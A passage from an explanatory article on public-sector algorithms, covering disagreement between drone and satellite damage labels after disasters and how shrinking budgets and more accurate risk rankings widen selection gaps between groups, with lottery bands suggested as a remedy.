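| Satellite | 37.0% | 20.9% |

The committee usually agreed with the single reviewer's label changes. Most of the committee's corrections were to labels the reviewer had left unchanged. The review therefore helped, but mainly when the reviewer noticed a problem.

Neither study had inspections on the ground, so none of these figures shows which label is correct. Drone images show more detail, but flood damage inside a house may be invisible from the air. Manzini and colleagues cite a 2024 US National Academies report on Hurricane Laura. After the hurricane, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone images instead of physical inspections. People mislabelled the damage, so repairable houses were demolished. The agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

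A model's accuracy score has the same weakness. A model could match every satellite label in its test and still disagree with the drone labels for nearly a third of the buildings. Inspecting a house before demolishing it is almost certainly worth the cost, because H in the first rule then includes the value of a home. For lower-stakes decisions, such as where to deliver tarpaulins, officials could inspect a random sample of buildings to learn how far to trust the map. They would first need a way to convert between damage scales, since ground inspectors use different ones.

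### Ranking when resources shrink

Smaller budgets also change who or what gets help under a ranking. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) gives an example based on the shelter population of a large North American city. Suppose the city gives permanent housing to families first and has enough for only 5% of the people in shelters. Refugees are more likely than others to be in families, so 5.5% of them get housing, compared with 4.4% of non-refugees. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees' chances are about 26% higher. Reserving fixed shares for families and single adults would reduce that relative advantage to 13%.

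Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that greater accuracy widens such gaps. In their model, risk follows a bell curve in each of two groups, and the average is higher in one group by Δ. An agency serves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t, and the score tracks true risk with accuracy ρ, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect ranking. When the threshold is very high, the ratio of the higher-risk group's chance of selection to the other group's grows roughly in proportion to exp(tρΔ). Scarcity raises t, so scarcity and accuracy each amplify the other's effect on this ratio.

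The table applies their set-up to two groups of equal size whose average risks differ by half a standard deviation. It shows how many times more likely a member of the higher-risk group is to be selected than a member of the lower-risk group.

| Share of people served | Weak ranking (ρ = 0.2) | Perfect ranking (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 3.9 |

Moon and colleagues found similar ratios with real risk scores when they assumed that only 5% of cases could be served. Breast-cancer mortality scores in the United States would select 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of White patients. Scores for families at a Toronto child-welfare agency would select 9.1% of those in the inner city and 3.2% of those further out. Adding random noise to the scores narrowed the gaps.

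The mathematics is sound, but a wide gap is not necessarily unfair. If one group has more people in need, an accurate ranking should select more of them, and noise narrows the gap by giving help to people who need it less. In the pest-control budget, noise would mean spraying more clean areas. The gap is more worrying when the difference in scores comes from poor records. A remote valley with few past surveys may get a slightly low score, which hardly matters if the agency can visit half of all areas. If it can visit only 1%, the valley may get no visits, and therefore no new data to correct the score.

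Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies test their rankings under smaller budgets. If the gaps grow sharply, an agency could put cases with similar scores into one band and choose among them by lottery. The agency loses little by doing this when the model can't reliably distinguish those cases. It can check this by comparing survey results at the top and bottom of the band. A lottery also gives every case in the band a known chance of a visit, so analysts can weight the findings correctly when they retrain the model.
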